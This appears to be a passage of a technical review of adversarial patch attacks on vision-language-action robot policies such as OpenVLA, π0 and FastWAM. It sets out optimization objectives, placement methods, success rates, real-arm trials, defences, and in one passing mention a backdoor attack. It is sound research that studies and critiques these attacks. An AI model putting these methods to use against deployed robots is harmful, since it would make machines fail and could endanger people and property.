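The attack needs white-box access in the usual sense, because it uses the policy's gradients and internal attention maps. Xiaofei Wang and colleagues call this access "gray-box" because the attacker can't change the policy's weights or command the robot.

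The attack fits each patch to the opening of a particular run, so the patch is not universal. Making one takes about 50 seconds on an H100 GPU, while the longest LIBERO run in these tests lasts 26 simulated seconds. A simulator can pause and wait for the patch, but a real robot would have finished or run out of time by then. A more realistic attacker would film the start of one run and use the resulting patch on a later repetition of the same task, but someone who can film the start could often film the rest too. The study is therefore most useful as a test of how few images an attack needs.

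### Choosing the location from attention

The attack places the patch where the image gets the most attention from the instruction tokens. OpenVLA divides its image into a 16-by-16 grid of tiles. For the last frame the attacker sees, the attack sums the attention from each instruction token to each tile over the model's attention heads, then scores each tile by the highest sum from any token. Using the maximum instead of the average keeps a tile's score high even if the tile matters to only one word. If "bowl" gives a tile 0.9 and nine other tokens give it 0, the average is 0.09 but the maximum is 0.9.

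The attack then slides a window of three by three tiles over the grid and picks the position with the highest total. The resulting patch is 42 pixels wide and covers about 3.5% of the image, compared with 5% in the main UADA and EDPA tests.

On the ten Goal tasks, Xiaofei Wang's group found that this choice did consistently better than a random location, though they show the results only in a chart and give no average. They also tried averaging the attention over all the frames seen instead of using only the last one. With 30 frames, using the last frame gave a failure rate of 81.0%, and averaging gave 77.7%. With ten frames, the rates were almost equal, at 58.7% and 58.0%.

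An unoptimized patch in the attention-chosen spot would have been a more informative comparison. OpenVLA's attention tends to fall on the arm and the objects in the task, so a patch placed there may simply hide the bowl. A random location usually hides less, and some of the gain could come from that. Noise patches may have harmed OpenVLA in the same way in the tests by Xu and colleagues. *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks* has no such control in simulation. (Attention is not the only guide to a good location: *One Patch, Many Policies* (2026) places the patch beneath the object that the arm has to move.)

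### Moving the attention and bending the path

Two losses determine what the patch looks like. The first concerns the nouns in the instruction. For each noun n and frame t, the attack computes the centre of the noun's attention on the tile grid, once without the patch, (x, y), and once with it, (x̂, ŷ). The patch should minimize

L_sem = −Σₜ Σₙ [ (x̂ − x)² + (ŷ − y)² ]

If the attention for "bowl" is centred on column 4, row 5, and the patch moves it to column 10, row 13, the shift contributes 6² + 8² = 100. In example images, the attention peak moved from the correct object to the background or to an area next to the patch. The group treats this shift as a proxy for a broken link between word and object, but doesn't claim that it explains the policy's decision.

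The second loss concerns the arm's path. The attack takes the gripper's positions in the frames it has seen and extends them with straight lines in 100 random directions. It fits a smooth curve through each extended path and measures the highest curvature, which is large where the path bends sharply. It then selects the direction d* that raises the curvature most, and rewards the patch for turning the policy's movements aₜ towards it:

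L_traj = −Σₜ cos(aₜ, d*)

Because each extension is a straight line, the sharp bend should lie near where the extension begins. A patch that achieved this goal perfectly would turn the arm once and then send it straight on. This makes the loss similar to that of the targeted attack TMA, which also aims for a fixed action, except that this attack picks the direction based on the arm's recent movement.

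The plotted paths do wind, though, with overshoots and detours, probably because the policy keeps correcting its course while the patch keeps turning it away. On the Long suite, the policy's first movement after the patch appeared usually pointed 30 to 60 degrees away from the movement it would have made without the patch, so the patch changed the direction immediately but rarely reversed it.

### Results with 10 to 40 frames

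Xiaofei Wang's group ran OpenVLA for 1,000 attempts per suite and gave the older attacks the same frames and number of optimization steps. The table shows averages over the four suites.

| Frames the attacker sees | UADA | UPA | TMA | Attention-placed patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 23.6% | 34.1% | 33.1% | 58.7% |
| 20 | 42.4% | 42.8% | 42.8% | 72.7% |
| 30 | 58.9% | 55.9% | 55.0% | 81.0% |
| 40 | 56.5% | 55.1% | 54.8% | 80.7% |

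The new attack leads by more than 20 points at every length. But UADA had reached 100% on the same policy in the study that introduced it, so the comparison applies to an attacker with little data and computing time. In the group's timing test, a UADA-style optimization over a complete run took 6 to 13 minutes, while a full UADA patch takes about 15 hours. The older attacks probably ran for far too few steps to reach full strength.

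The figures also lack a no-patch baseline, and one of them is hard to believe. With ten frames, OpenVLA failed only 12.0% of Long attempts under UADA. It normally fails about 46% of them with no patch, and a patch can hardly have improved the policy that much. The group defines attack success rate as one minus the success rate under attack, which is an absolute rate, but the 12.0% makes more sense as a relative one. If it is relative, the missing baseline matters less because the rate without a patch would be close to zero, though the lack of a random-patch comparison would still matter.

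A second measure, which also counts delays, fits this reading. A failed attempt scores 1, and a successful one scores the share of its spare time that the attack used up. For example, if the arm needs 100 steps without a patch and 160 with one, and the limit is 220, the 60-step delay scores 60/121, or about 0.5. The delay can be calculated only if the arm also succeeded without the patch, because otherwise there is no finishing time to compare against.

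By this measure, UADA's result on Long rises from 12.0% to 73.3%. The successful attempts must therefore have lost about 70% of their spare time on average, so the patch slowed the arm a great deal but rarely stopped it from finishing. With 30 frames, counting delays cuts the new attack's lead over UADA from 22 points to about nine. A tighter step limit would probably turn many of UADA's delays into failures and shrink the lead in the table.

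With 30 frames, removing the attention loss lowers the average failure rate from 81.0% to 64.2%, and removing the path loss lowers it to 67.0%. The attention loss matters most on the Long suite, where the rate falls from 86.6% to 58.5% without it. On Object, the path loss matters more than the attention loss. With ten frames the results are less consistent, and the attack does slightly better with one loss missing on Spatial (34.9% against 33.4%) and Goal (49.2% against 47.0%).

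The group says it ran these comparisons on "representative tasks", but the figures for the full attack are identical to those for the complete suites. If the weakened versions ran on a selection of tasks and the full attack on all ten, the choice of tasks could explain some of the gap.

The attack also worked on Hume, a newer VLA policy with a different architecture. With 30 frames, Hume failed 84.2% of attempts on average, and about 74% when either loss was removed. The group does not report how often Hume fails without a patch, or how any older attack affects it.

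### When the attack weakens

Xiaofei Wang and colleagues report that the attack has little information to use with only ten frames, and the failure rate is as low as 33.4% on Spatial and 47.0% on Goal. They consider Spatial harder to disrupt in general because its movements are short and tightly constrained, so the policy can correct small deviations before the end. They attribute the slight drop between 30 and 40 frames in the shorter suites to the longer wait, which leaves less of the task to disturb. They conclude that the attack works best with a moderate number of frames on longer tasks.

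The paper's table supports the first point better than the others. Object has the second-shortest step limit, 280, yet the highest failure rate at 30 frames (90.7%), and its rate is already 83.2% with ten. Goal has a longer limit than Spatial but a slightly lower failure rate (72.8% against 73.8%). The drops between 30 and 40 frames are at most 1.4 points and could be chance. Task length seems to explain little, and differences between scenes, such as how much of the target object the patch hides, may explain more.

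The group also notes that the method needs attention maps or a similar signal that links words to image regions, so it doesn't apply to a policy that the attacker can only query.

### A printed patch on a ROKAE arm

The June study includes one of the larger real-robot tests of a patch. OpenVLA-7B controlled a ROKAE xMate ER7 Pro arm with a two-finger gripper, using a single overhead camera. The group printed the patch as an 18 cm square and mounted it on a rigid support in the workspace, roughly facing the camera. They ran two tasks, each 50 times without the patch and 50 times with it.

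| Task | Success without patch | Success with patch |
|---|---|---|
| Put the ranch bottle into the pot | 72% (36 of 50) | 12% (6 of 50) |
| Move the toy tiger from the red bowl to the gray bowl | 58% (29 of 50) | 8% (4 of 50) |

Drops of 60 and 50 points are far too large to be chance. The test is better controlled than the UR10e trial with UADA because it includes the success rate without a patch on the same tasks. But it has no trials with an ordinary picture on the same support, which matters because an 18 cm card is large on a tabletop and could hide part of the scene.

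It is also unclear whether the real-world test reproduced the partial view. The group doesn't report how many frames the attacker used, whether attention determined where the card stood, or whether the card entered the scene only after the run had begun. If one card was in the scene from the start in all fifty runs, the test shows that a printed patch can disrupt OpenVLA but gives little evidence about attackers who see only the first frames.

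### Taking the patch away

A patch can harm a task in two ways. It changes the policy's actions while it is in view, and those actions leave the arm and objects in different positions than they would otherwise be in. Wu and colleagues isolated the second effect by removing the patch and letting the same policy continue with clean images. They count an effect as persistent if the policy then completes the task less often than it does after a comparable unoptimized disturbance.

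Most of the tests were on OpenVLA-OFT, which outputs actions in chunks of eight steps, and used the Long and Goal suites. The attack was EDPA, the attack on visual features, with a patch pasted into both the third-person and the wrist image. With the patch in view throughout, success fell from 91.0% to 9.0% on Long and from 94.0% to 20.0% on Goal. A random patch cut success to 80.0% on Long and left it almost unchanged on Goal (95.0%).

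Wu's group timed the patch's removal from its onset, when it begins to have a clear effect, which can be later than when it appears. They set a threshold that a random patch's effect on the actions exceeds only 5% of the time, and defined the onset as the first of two consecutive chunks in which the adversarial patch's effect exceeds it. The median onset was step 10 on Goal but step 58 on Long, almost three seconds into the run. The group removed the patch at the onset or one, two or five chunks later, with five chunks lasting two seconds.

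To make the comparison fair, they saved the simulator's state at each of these moments and restarted the policy from it with the same number of steps left. A standard LIBERO snapshot omits the gripper's internal command, the camera observation at the moment of saving, and some variables that determine where fixtures stand and how they look. Without the gripper command, the first action after a restart could be off by 0.148 on the normalized scale, and omitting the fixture variables changed some pixels by up to 198 out of 255. They added the missing parts and checked that a restarted run reproduced the original actions exactly.

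### Four controls

The policy might recover poorly for reasons that have nothing to do with adversarial optimization, so Wu's group ran each attempt under four other conditions:

- no disturbance at all
- a random patch of the same size in the same place
- no patch, but random errors added to the actions, with the same average size as those the adversarial patch caused
- the same, except that the random error keeps one direction for the whole attempt

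The last two controls add random errors that match the average size of the adversarial patch's effect, so if the patch changes the numbers in the action by 0.2 on average at some point, the random error also averages 0.2. The fourth condition is included in case persistent errors in one direction do more damage than errors that partly cancel out. The table gives the share of attempts that the policy completed after the disturbance ended. It omits the undisturbed runs, which all succeeded.

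| Disturbance ends | Long: EDPA patch | Long: fixed-direction errors | Long: random patch | Goal: EDPA patch | Goal: fixed-direction errors | Goal: random patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At onset | 77.9% | 92.2% | 94.8% | 96.8% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.4 seconds later | 70.7% | 96.0% | 93.3% | 93.5% | 96.7% | 97.8% |
| 0.8 seconds later | 64.9% | 94.6% | 94.6% | 75.0% | 92.4% | 96.7% |
| 2 seconds later | 36.2% | 87.0% | 95.7% | 39.3% | 85.4% | 93.3% |

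After two seconds, OpenVLA-OFT recovered from the adversarial patch in well under half of the attempts, but from fixed-direction errors of the same average size in more than 85%. Random errors that changed direction did slightly less harm (89.9% recovery on Long and 93.3% on Goal). On Long, the recovery rate was 50.7 percentage points lower with the patch than with fixed-direction errors (95% confidence interval 37.7 to 62.3). It was lower with the patch in all ten Long tasks and nine of the ten Goal tasks. Each rate comes from 69 to 93 attempts.

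Wu's group repeated the test with the original OpenVLA on Long, comparing the EDPA patch only with the random patch. When they removed the patch at the onset, OpenVLA completed 29.4% of attempts after the EDPA patch and 55.9% after the random patch. When they removed it two seconds later, the rates were 3.0% and 42.4%, from 33 attempts. So a random patch did lasting harm to this policy too. OpenVLA and OpenVLA-OFT share a base model, so the result has not yet been shown for a policy with a different one, such as π0.

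### Why the policy doesn't recover

On Long, the arm may have made recovery harder by pushing objects around. The gripper was in contact with the scene for an average of 8.9 steps under the adversarial patch, 3.9 under the random patch and 0.5 without a patch. However, no object left the workspace, and every failed attempt ended by running out of steps. On Goal, contact was negligible in every condition, yet recovery fell almost as far, so the drop there must be due mostly to where the arm ended up.

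Wu and colleagues conclude that the attack leaves the policy less able to finish the task in the remaining steps, without irreversibly damaging the scene. They don't claim to have found the mechanism. A plausible explanation is that the training demonstrations contain too few recoveries. Running out of time is a weaker explanation, because on Long, two seconds after the median onset is about step 98, which would leave more than 400 steps under the common limit of 520.

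The errors the patch causes also keep their direction. On Long, Wu's group found an average cosine of 0.813 between errors in consecutive chunks under the adversarial patch, compared with 0.370 under the random patch. But persistence can't fully explain the harm, since the fixed-direction errors did much less damage.

The controls match the average size of the error across the action's components but not how it is divided among them. Suppose the adversarial patch shifts movement along x by 1.4 and leaves the other six numbers alone, for an average error of 0.2. A random error of the same average size would spread over all seven numbers, including rotation and the gripper, and might move the hand much less far. The adversarial patch could therefore be more harmful because it concentrates its errors on the movements that carry the arm away from the task. This would still be an effect of optimization,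 but a fairly simple one. A control that copies the error's share in each degree of freedom would test for it. Wu's group could also use its exact snapshots to restore the arm's position while leaving the objects displaced, or the reverse, to find out whether the arm's displacement or the objects' prevents recovery.

The table implies that a defence must act soon after an attack begins. Wu and colleagues trained an adapter, a small addition to the policy's weights, to act correctly from states that an attack had produced, with the patch still in view. Switching it on one chunk after the attack began raised success from 7.7% to 47.4% on Long and from 21.4% to 88.1% on Goal. Switching it on after five chunks raised success to only 20.5% on Long and 39.3% on Goal. Ordinary training on patched images did about as well at both times, so how soon the defence began mattered more than the training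 method. Each of these runs used only 26 to 28 attempts per suite.

### The Franka arm that resumed

In the trial by Han and colleagues, by contrast, a Franka arm resumed its task each time they removed the printed patch. The most important difference is probably what the patch made the arm do. DURA's patch held the arm nearly still, so the scene had barely changed when the camera's view cleared. EDPA has no target action, and its patch pushed the arm off its path for up to two seconds after the onset.

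The two groups also defined recovery differently. Wu's group required the policy to complete the task within the remaining steps. Han's group showed that the arm started moving towards its task again, and then put the patch back. An arm can resume sensibly and still fail to finish. A single demonstration could also succeed when the recovery rate is low, since OpenVLA-OFT recovered in more than a third of attempts even after two seconds. The tests may also have used different policies, and they used different camera setups, with one fixed view on the Franka and two patched images in simulation.

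Running Wu's removal test with a freezing patch would distinguish between these explanations. If standing still protects the task, recovery should stay near 100% however long the patch is in view. If the arm drifts while supposedly frozen, recovery should start to fall, and the snapshots would show how many centimetres of drift the policy can tolerate.

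## A small patch on the gripper, seen by the wrist camera

Attacks on policies with two cameras, such as EDPA on π0, usually put a patch in both images. *DRIFT* (Tae and Lee, August 2026) showed that patching the wrist image alone can be enough. The patch covers about 2% of π0's wrist image, at a spot where the gripper is visible, and leaves the third-person image unchanged. In simulation, it made π0 fail nearly every task. Tae and Lee describe the patch as a sticker on the gripper, but they tested it only in software.

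### The reputation of flow-matching policies

π0 and π0.5 had seemed harder to disturb than OpenVLA. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *RobustVLA*, ran public versions of OpenVLA, π0-FAST and π0 in LIBERO under 17 kinds of disturbance. Five of these altered the actions, six the camera images, three the surroundings and three the instruction. π0 finished 27.9 percentage points ahead of OpenVLA and 5.1 points ahead of π0-FAST. Since π0 and π0-FAST share a vision-language model, Guo's group credits the 5.1 points to π0's way of producing actions.

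Much of π0's lead over OpenVLA probably has little to do with robustness, because π0 was already 17.7 points ahead with no disturbance in the comparison by Kim and colleagues. Disturbances still reduced π0's success rate from 96.0% to 62.6% on average, and to 20.8% when some pixels in the image were dead. Motion blur, extra objects and changed lighting each lowered it by less than three points.

*RobustVLA* measures how π0 copes with ordinary image disturbances, whereas a patch attacker searches for the worst pattern available. A policy can handle ordinary disturbances well and still do badly against an optimized patch, so a successful patch attack doesn't contradict the paper's figures.

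Tae and Lee go further and call the robustness of flow-matching policies largely illusory. They argue that earlier attacks failed on π0 because they didn't target the process that produces its actions. UADA targets the final action, and EDPA targets the visual features. This can't be the whole explanation, because VLA-Hijack doesn't target that process either and still made π0 fail most tasks.

### From noise to an action chunk in ten steps

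To denoise an action chunk, π0's network receives the chunk's current numbers, random at first, along with the camera images, the instruction and the arm's position. It predicts a velocity, meaning how fast and in which direction each number should change. The software moves the numbers a tenth of the way and repeats this ten times:

A ← A + 0.1 · v(A, o)

Here A is the unfinished chunk, v the predicted velocity and o everything the policy receives from outside. Suppose one number in the chunk starts at 0.8 and should end at −0.2. The correct velocity is −1.0, which lowers the number by 0.1 per step until it reaches −0.2. If a patch changes the first velocity to −0.5, the number is 0.75 after one step instead of 0.7. The next prediction starts from this wrong value, and the error may shrink or grow depending on the velocities that follow.

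In these tests the arm carried out the first five actions of each chunk before the policy received new images.

### Attacking the first step

DRIFT looks for the patch that changes the first of the ten velocities the most. It maximizes

L_DRIFT = E[ ‖ v(A₀, o⁺) − v(A₀, o) ‖² ]

where A₀ is the starting noise, o the clean input and o⁺ the same input with the patch in the wrist image. The average runs over a pool of 696 wrist images from LIBERO, which makes the patch universal. The attacker needs the policy's weights but no correct action to compare against. Each update requires one pass through the velocity prediction forwards and one backwards, about a tenth of the cost of attacking all ten steps.

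Tae and Lee optimized a separate patch against each of the ten steps. On π0, the patches for any of the first six steps made essentially all tasks fail, and those for the last four made almost none fail. The failure rates for the first six were too close to 100% to rank, so Tae and Lee chose the first step partly because it takes the least compute.

Their explanation is that an error in the first velocity can grow as it passes through the nine remaining steps, while an error near the end has few steps left in which to grow. *FlowHijack* (2026) had used the same early phase for a backdoor attack, in which someone tampers with the policy's training so that a trigger in the scene later causes harmful behaviour.

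The cascade may be real, but the ten patches don't isolate it. At test time the patch is in the wrist image throughout, so it affects all ten velocities, whether the attacker optimized it against the first step or the last. To test the cascade, one could give the network the patched image at the first step and the clean image at the other nine.

The way these policies learn suggests another reason why the early steps matter. In training, the network learns to predict A − ε, where A is the demonstrated chunk and ε the noise. At the first step its input is pure noise, which contains no information about the right action. The best possible prediction is then the average chunk for the current input, minus the noise:

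v(ε, o) = E[A | o] − ε

The noise is the same with and without the patch, so it cancels in the difference:

v(ε, o⁺) − v(ε, o) = E[A | o⁺] − E[A | o]

For a well-trained network, DRIFT thus pushes the average predicted action chunk as far as it can from the clean one. In later steps, the half-finished chunk already reveals much of the action, so the network relies less on the image and a patch has less effect. That would explain why patches from the last four steps are weak, without assuming a cascade.

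It also makes DRIFT more similar to UADA than its name suggests, since both try to shift the action. DRIFT does so at the one step where a single prediction stands in for the whole chunk. A real network only approximates this formula, so the two objectives won't be identical in practice.

Pan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Flow-Matching Embodied Policies with Trajectory-Coupled Adversarial Perturbations*, also attack π0.5 through its velocities in LIBERO. They likewise note that an objective based only on the finished action doesn't directly target the intermediate steps.

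### Why more steps made a weaker patch

On π0, Tae and Lee found that a patch optimized against several early steps was weaker than one optimized against the first step alone. The table shows the share of solvable tasks that each patch broke, averaged over three random seeds.

| Steps attacked | Spatial | Goal | Object | Long | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First only (DRIFT) | 100% | 99.7% | 100% | 99.6% | 99.8% |
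| First three | 73.8% | 59.4% | 90.3% | 86.5% | 77.5% |
| First five | 72.3% | 67.0% | 95.3% | 84.1% | 79.7% |

Tae and Lee attribute this to conflicting gradients. Each step's gradient gives the change to every pixel that would increase the velocity difference at that step. If one step's gradient makes a pixel brighter and another's makes it darker, the two partly cancel when the attack adds them up. The gradients of the first and last steps point in partly opposite directions, with a cosine of about −0.35. Tae and Lee also found that the length of the summed gradient, divided by the sum of the separate lengths, falls from 1.00 for one step to 0.45 for all ten.

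The measurements fit the ten-step case better than the three-step case. The first step's gradient is well aligned with those of its immediate neighbours, so attacking three steps should produce little conflict between gradients. But the whole drop in the table occurs between one step and three, and five steps did no worse than three. DRIFT also updates the patch using only the sign of each gradient component, so a shorter gradient doesn't slow the optimization, and only a change in the gradient's direction can hurt it.

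The results for three and five steps are also noisy. On Goal, the three-step patches had a standard deviation of 27.7 points across seeds. A table in the supplement lists 92% for three steps and 77% for five, with no explanation of why these differ from the main results. The longer objectives may make the optimization less reliable within the number of updates Tae and Lee allowed, in which case more updates might close the gap. The advantage of the first step is well supported for π0 under these settings, but the reason is less certain.

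Tae and Lee contrast this with *FlowHijack*, which they say needs a wide range of early steps. Installing a backdoor means training the network to produce new velocities, and a narrow range of steps gives it too little to learn from. A patch attack leaves the network unchanged and only requires an input that already makes it produce bad velocities.

### Results on π0 and π0.5

Tae and Lee tested public versions of π0 and π0.5, fine-tuned on LIBERO. They ran 100 attempts per suite, ten for each task, and repeated the experiment with three seeds. They optimized the patch on images from the Spatial suite and used it unchanged on the other three suites.

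They report a relative attack success rate, which is close to the absolute rate here because the policies succeeded in 95.0% (π0) and 97.3% (π0.5) of attempts without a patch. The reference action for NAD in the table is the one the same policy outputs for the clean image, whereas Wang and colleagues used the demonstrated action.

| Patch in the wrist image | π0: patch width | π0: attack success | π0: NAD | π0.5: patch width | π0.5: attack success | π0.5: NAD |
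|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 32 pixels | 3.7% | 3.6% | 64 pixels | 6.5% | 2.7% |
| UADA | 32 pixels | 13.2% | 4.3% | 64 pixels | 30.5% | 3.9% |
| EDPA | 64 pixels | 25.3% | 5.4% | 64 pixels | 1.5% | 2.1% |
| DRIFT | 32 pixels | 99.8% | 8.5% | 64 pixels | 99.3% | 20.0% |

The percentages for DRIFT on π0 correspond to two successes in 1,200 attempts. The random patch in the same place did almost no harm, so covering part of the gripper can't explain the result. π0.5 needed a patch with four times the area, about 8% of the wrist image.

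The task still failed even though the third-person image and the arm's measured position stayed clean. This may be the most important result for a robot's owner, who might expect a second camera to provide a backup. EDPA had done far less harm to π0, even with a patch in both images.

The patch worked almost as well on the suites it wasn't made for (at least 99.6% on π0 and 97.3% on π0.5). This is limited evidence that it works in varied settings, because the objects and tasks change between suites but the gripper looks the same in all of them, and the patch always covered the same pixels.

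The comparison with UADA and EDPA is weaker than the one with the random patch. Tae and Lee reimplemented both attacks and gave them the same number of updates as DRIFT. Their version of UADA maximizes the squared distance between the final chunks with and without the patch, while the original aims for the far end of the action range. Their version also backpropagates through all ten denoising steps, which probably makes it harder to optimize.

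UADA's results varied widely between seeds. On π0.5's Spatial tasks, its attack success averaged 34.7% over three seeds, with a standard deviation of 46.2 points. Three percentages can have that mean and standard deviation only if one is close to 90% or higher and the other two are low. The same is true of the Object tasks, where the mean was 33.0% and the standard deviation 47.4. So in each suite, one UADA patch made the policy fail most or all of the tasks it could otherwise solve, and the other two had little effect. An attack on the final action can evidently defeat a flow-matching policy, but in these tests it rarely found an effective patch.

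On π0.5, EDPA did less harm than the random patch, so this version of it had essentially no effect. On π0, EDPA was ineffective at 32 pixels, so Tae and Lee used a 64-pixel patch. They report no results for a random patch of that size on π0, so some of the 25.3% may come from covering four times the area.

### A gripper that closes on nothing

Tae and Lee plotted the arm's path in five Spatial tasks, with and without the patch. With the patch, π0 closed the gripper within the first seven steps every time, after 3.8 steps on average. Without it, the gripper closed around step 46, when the arm had reached the bowl.

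The arm moved an average of 40.6 cm, farther than in the clean runs, so it did not freeze, but its closest approach to the object averaged 18.6 cm. Tae and Lee call this a "phantom grasp". They report that it appears across all tasks, but the measurements come from these five runs. The closed fingers and the failure to reach the object may be separate errors. An arm with closed fingers could still travel to the bowl, and this one didn't, so the patch must have changed the movement as well.

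The objective does not single out the gripper. Early closing may be an easy error to trigger from this part of the image, where the fingers are normally visible. The objective's squared distance could also explain it, because it favors large changes, and switching between the gripper's two states is a bigger change than most adjustments to the arm's movement. Optimizing the patch with the gripper command left out of the objective would show whether the arm still moves incorrectly.

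The gripper also helps explain why the average NAD on π0 is only 8.5% when nearly every task fails. If NAD averages over all seven numbers in an action, a robot with the wrong gripper command at every step and the other six numbers correct would have an NAD of 14.3% and never pick anything up. Small errors in movement are harmful too. Guo's group found that adding noise of 2.5% of the allowed range to π0's actions cut its success rate to 52.4%, and that 5% noise made it fail completely.

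NAD doesn't track failure across policies either. It is 20.0% on π0.5, more than twice its value on π0, but the attack success rates on the two policies are almost equal.

The supplement to *DRIFT* examines attention in one Spatial task. Over the first three steps shown, the patch's part of the wrist image received 1.7% of the attention for the word "bowl" without the patch and 28 to 33% with it. Attention spread evenly by area would put 3.5% there. Xu and colleagues had seen EDPA patches attract attention in a similar way on OpenVLA. Neither result shows that the shift in attention causes the failure. In the *DRIFT* task, the shift would have to explain why the gripper closes as well as why the arm misses the bowl.

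### How strong the pattern has to be

The optimization starts from a plain gray square. Tae and Lee tested how far the pixels have to depart from that gray before the attack works. With a limit of 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1 (about 13 on a scale from 0 to 255), the patch broke at most 8.2% of solvable tasks. With a limit of 0.1 (about 26), it broke 97%.

A patch restricted to shades of gray, which blends in better with the dark gripper, also reached 100%, though it needed about twice the limit. The limit applies to how much the patch differs from the gray square, not from the camera image, so even a patch with a faint pattern is still a visible square on the gripper.

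Because the rise is so steep, a weak version of the patch could look harmless in testing and a slightly stronger one could defeat the policy. The steepness is also a risk for the attacker, because anything that reduces the pattern's contrast might push the patch back below the threshold.

JPEG compression removes fine detail, which can weaken the patch. At mild compression (quality 75 or above), the patch still broke 75 to 100% of solvable tasks on Spatial and Object, and 38 to 94% on Goal. Once quality was down to about 50, attack success on those three suites fell to between 0 and 12%, but on Long it never dropped below 16%. Clean success stayed between 71 and 100%, so the defence lowers clean success in at least some settings.

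An attacker who knows about the compression can include it when optimizing the patch. At JPEG quality 50, this raised attack success from 2% to 28.7%, still far below the rate without compression. JPEG compression barely weakened DURA on OpenVLA, so the DRIFT patch seems to depend more on fine detail, as one might expect from a pattern only 32 pixels wide.

### Weak transfer between π0 and π0.5

Although π0.5 is π0's direct successor, patches hardly carried over between the two.

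| Patch made on | Tested on | Patch width | Average attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | π0.5 | 32 pixels | 0.4% |
| π0 | π0.5 | 64 pixels | 8.9% |
| π0.5 | π0 | 64 pixels | 24.7% |

The 0.4% includes two slightly negative suite results, where π0.5 happened to do better with the patch than without it. The 8.9% is close to the 6.5% that a random patch of the same size achieved on π0.5, so there is little sign of transfer from π0 to π0.5. The rate is higher from π0.5 to π0, with 41.4% on the Long suite. Without results for a random 64-pixel patch on π0, it is unclear how much of that comes from the optimized pattern.

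Tae and Lee conclude that both policies share the weakness in the first step but that each needs its own patch. An attacker would therefore need the weights of the policy on the robot, or at least of a very similar one. Nobody has reported how much of DRIFT's effect remains after a company fine-tunes its own copy of π0, although this may be the most common situation.

### A sticker that exists only in software

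The gripper is a sensible place for a wrist-camera patch because the camera moves with it, so a sticker there would stay at roughly the same place in the image. Tae and Lee pasted the pattern at a fixed spot in the image, which is therefore a better approximation for this attack than for most others. They estimate the sticker's size at 2 to 3 cm.

The pasted pattern is still an approximation of a physical sticker. A sticker on a finger would move as the gripper opens and closes. One on the gripper's body would appear at an angle, change in brightness as the arm moved through shadows, and blur if it were too close to the lens. A bowl in the gripper could cover it, whereas the pasted pattern stays in front of everything. The optimization did not vary position, angle or lighting. The results under JPEG compression suggest that losing some detail could weaken the attack considerably.

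Neither *DRIFT* nor its supplement tests a printed patch or a patch in the third-person image. The 99.8% therefore applies to software that can alter part of the wrist image, and how well a real sticker would work is unknown. A small trial could print the patch and a random pattern of the same size, fix each to a real gripper, and run π0 on a few tasks it normally completes. Because the gripper closes so early, a handful of attempts might show whether the printed patch has the same effect.

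*PASA-KV* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) adapted DRIFT's objective to attack three world action models through the main camera. These are policies that combine action generation with a learned model of how the scene will change. On LIBERO's Long suite, with 500 attempts per policy, success fell from 92.4% to 53.0% on FastWAM and from 96.8% to 89.2% on Cosmos Policy, and stayed at 92.4% on LingBot-VA. The objective worked less well here than in Tae and Lee's setting, but the policies, the camera and the implementation all changed at once, so any of them could be responsible.

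The same group ran the FastWAM version on a real AgileX Piper arm, with software again overlaying the patch on the head camera's image. In ten attempts at stacking bowls, the robot succeeded at least once against the adapted DRIFT patch and never against UADA or two other attacks. Later in 2026, *One Patch, Many Policies* retested DRIFT's objective with a patch optimized on FastWAM and placed under an object in the simulated scene. π0 still completed 34.75% of its attempts.

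## A patch under an object, seen by both cameras

The DRIFT patch stays at the same pixels of the wrist image throughout a task, which a sheet of paper on a table can't do. In *One Patch, Many Policies* (November 2026), Yiqian Liu, Yuqi Lin and colleagues put a patch in the scene itself. Their Object-Associated Patch Attack (OAPA) places a square on the simulated table beneath an object the robot has to move, and both cameras film it from their own positions. Across five policies, average success on LIBERO fell from 93–99% to 24–50%. Part of that drop comes from having any patterned square under the object.

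### How one square appears in two images

The square is 25 cm on each side, with about the same area as an A4 sheet, and its pattern is a grid of 50 by 50 cells. For each task, Liu's group chose one place for it, on the surface beneath the first movable object that the instruction mentions. The square stays there for the whole attempt, even after the robot has carried the object away.

Let u be a corner of the square, T the rotation and shift that place the square in the scene, and P_v the projection matrix of camera v, which holds the camera's position, direction and focal length. The corner appears in the image at

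x_v = π(P_v T u)

where π divides by the distance from the camera, so that distant things look small. The four projected corners outline a quadrilateral, and the software stretches the pattern to fit it.

Suppose both cameras have a focal length of 240 pixels. A 25 cm square that faces the third-person camera from a metre away is 240 × 0.25 / 1 = 60 pixels wide. If the camera looks at it from 60 degrees off the perpendicular, it is still about 60 pixels wide but only about 30 high. When the wrist camera is 25 cm above the table, the same square is 240 pixels wide, wider than the 224-pixel image. The patch therefore grows in the wrist view as the arm reaches for the object.

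The software also compares distances, and draws the patch at a pixel only if the patch is no farther from the camera than the surface already there, within a small tolerance. If the patch on the table is 100 cm away and the rim of a bowl in front of it is 96 cm away, the pixel shows the bowl. Once the arm lifts the bowl out of the way, the pixel shows the patch. The arm hides the patch in the same way.

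Liu's group used this calculation during optimization because it lets the gradients from both images update a single pattern. The group also varied the patch's rotation on the table, its brightness and its contrast, applying the same changes in both views. In the tests, the simulator itself drew the square as a surface that objects pass through. The optimization needs the cameras' positions, the scene's depth and the objects' positions, all of which a simulator provides. An attacker with the finished patch only has to lay it under the right object.

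*When Robots Obey the Patch* had also varied the patch's position, skew and rotation for UPA-RFAS, but at random, so the distortion didn't depend on the camera's actual position. Hui Lu and Yi Yu worked on both UPA-RFAS and OAPA.

### Pasted pixels work in one spot

A month before OAPA, Lu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) showed in *TAPDreamer* how much an attack can gain from keeping the patch at a fixed spot in the image. (This is Xuanyu Lu, not Hui Lu, who led UPA-RFAS.) They pasted an 81-pixel square adversarial patch into the upper left corner of the third-person image. The policy FastWAM, which succeeds in 97.65% of LIBERO attempts without a patch, failed all 2,000 attempts with it. With a random patch in the same corner, it succeeded in 81.45%.

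The group then moved the patch, unchanged, from the upper left corner to each of the other three. FastWAM succeeded in 93.5 to 95.0% of attempts, about as often as with random patches in those corners (93.8 to 97.55%). New patches optimized for each of the three corners brought success back to zero.

The moved copies may have failed partly because they were misaligned by one pixel. FastWAM's image encoder has a stage that works on a grid of 16-pixel cells. The original patch starts exactly on a cell boundary, while each moved copy starts at pixel 143 in at least one direction, one pixel short of the boundary at 144. Testing the same patch at pixel 144, or one pixel away from its original corner, would show whether the misalignment matters. If one pixel matters that much, the patch would be unlikely to work as a physical object.

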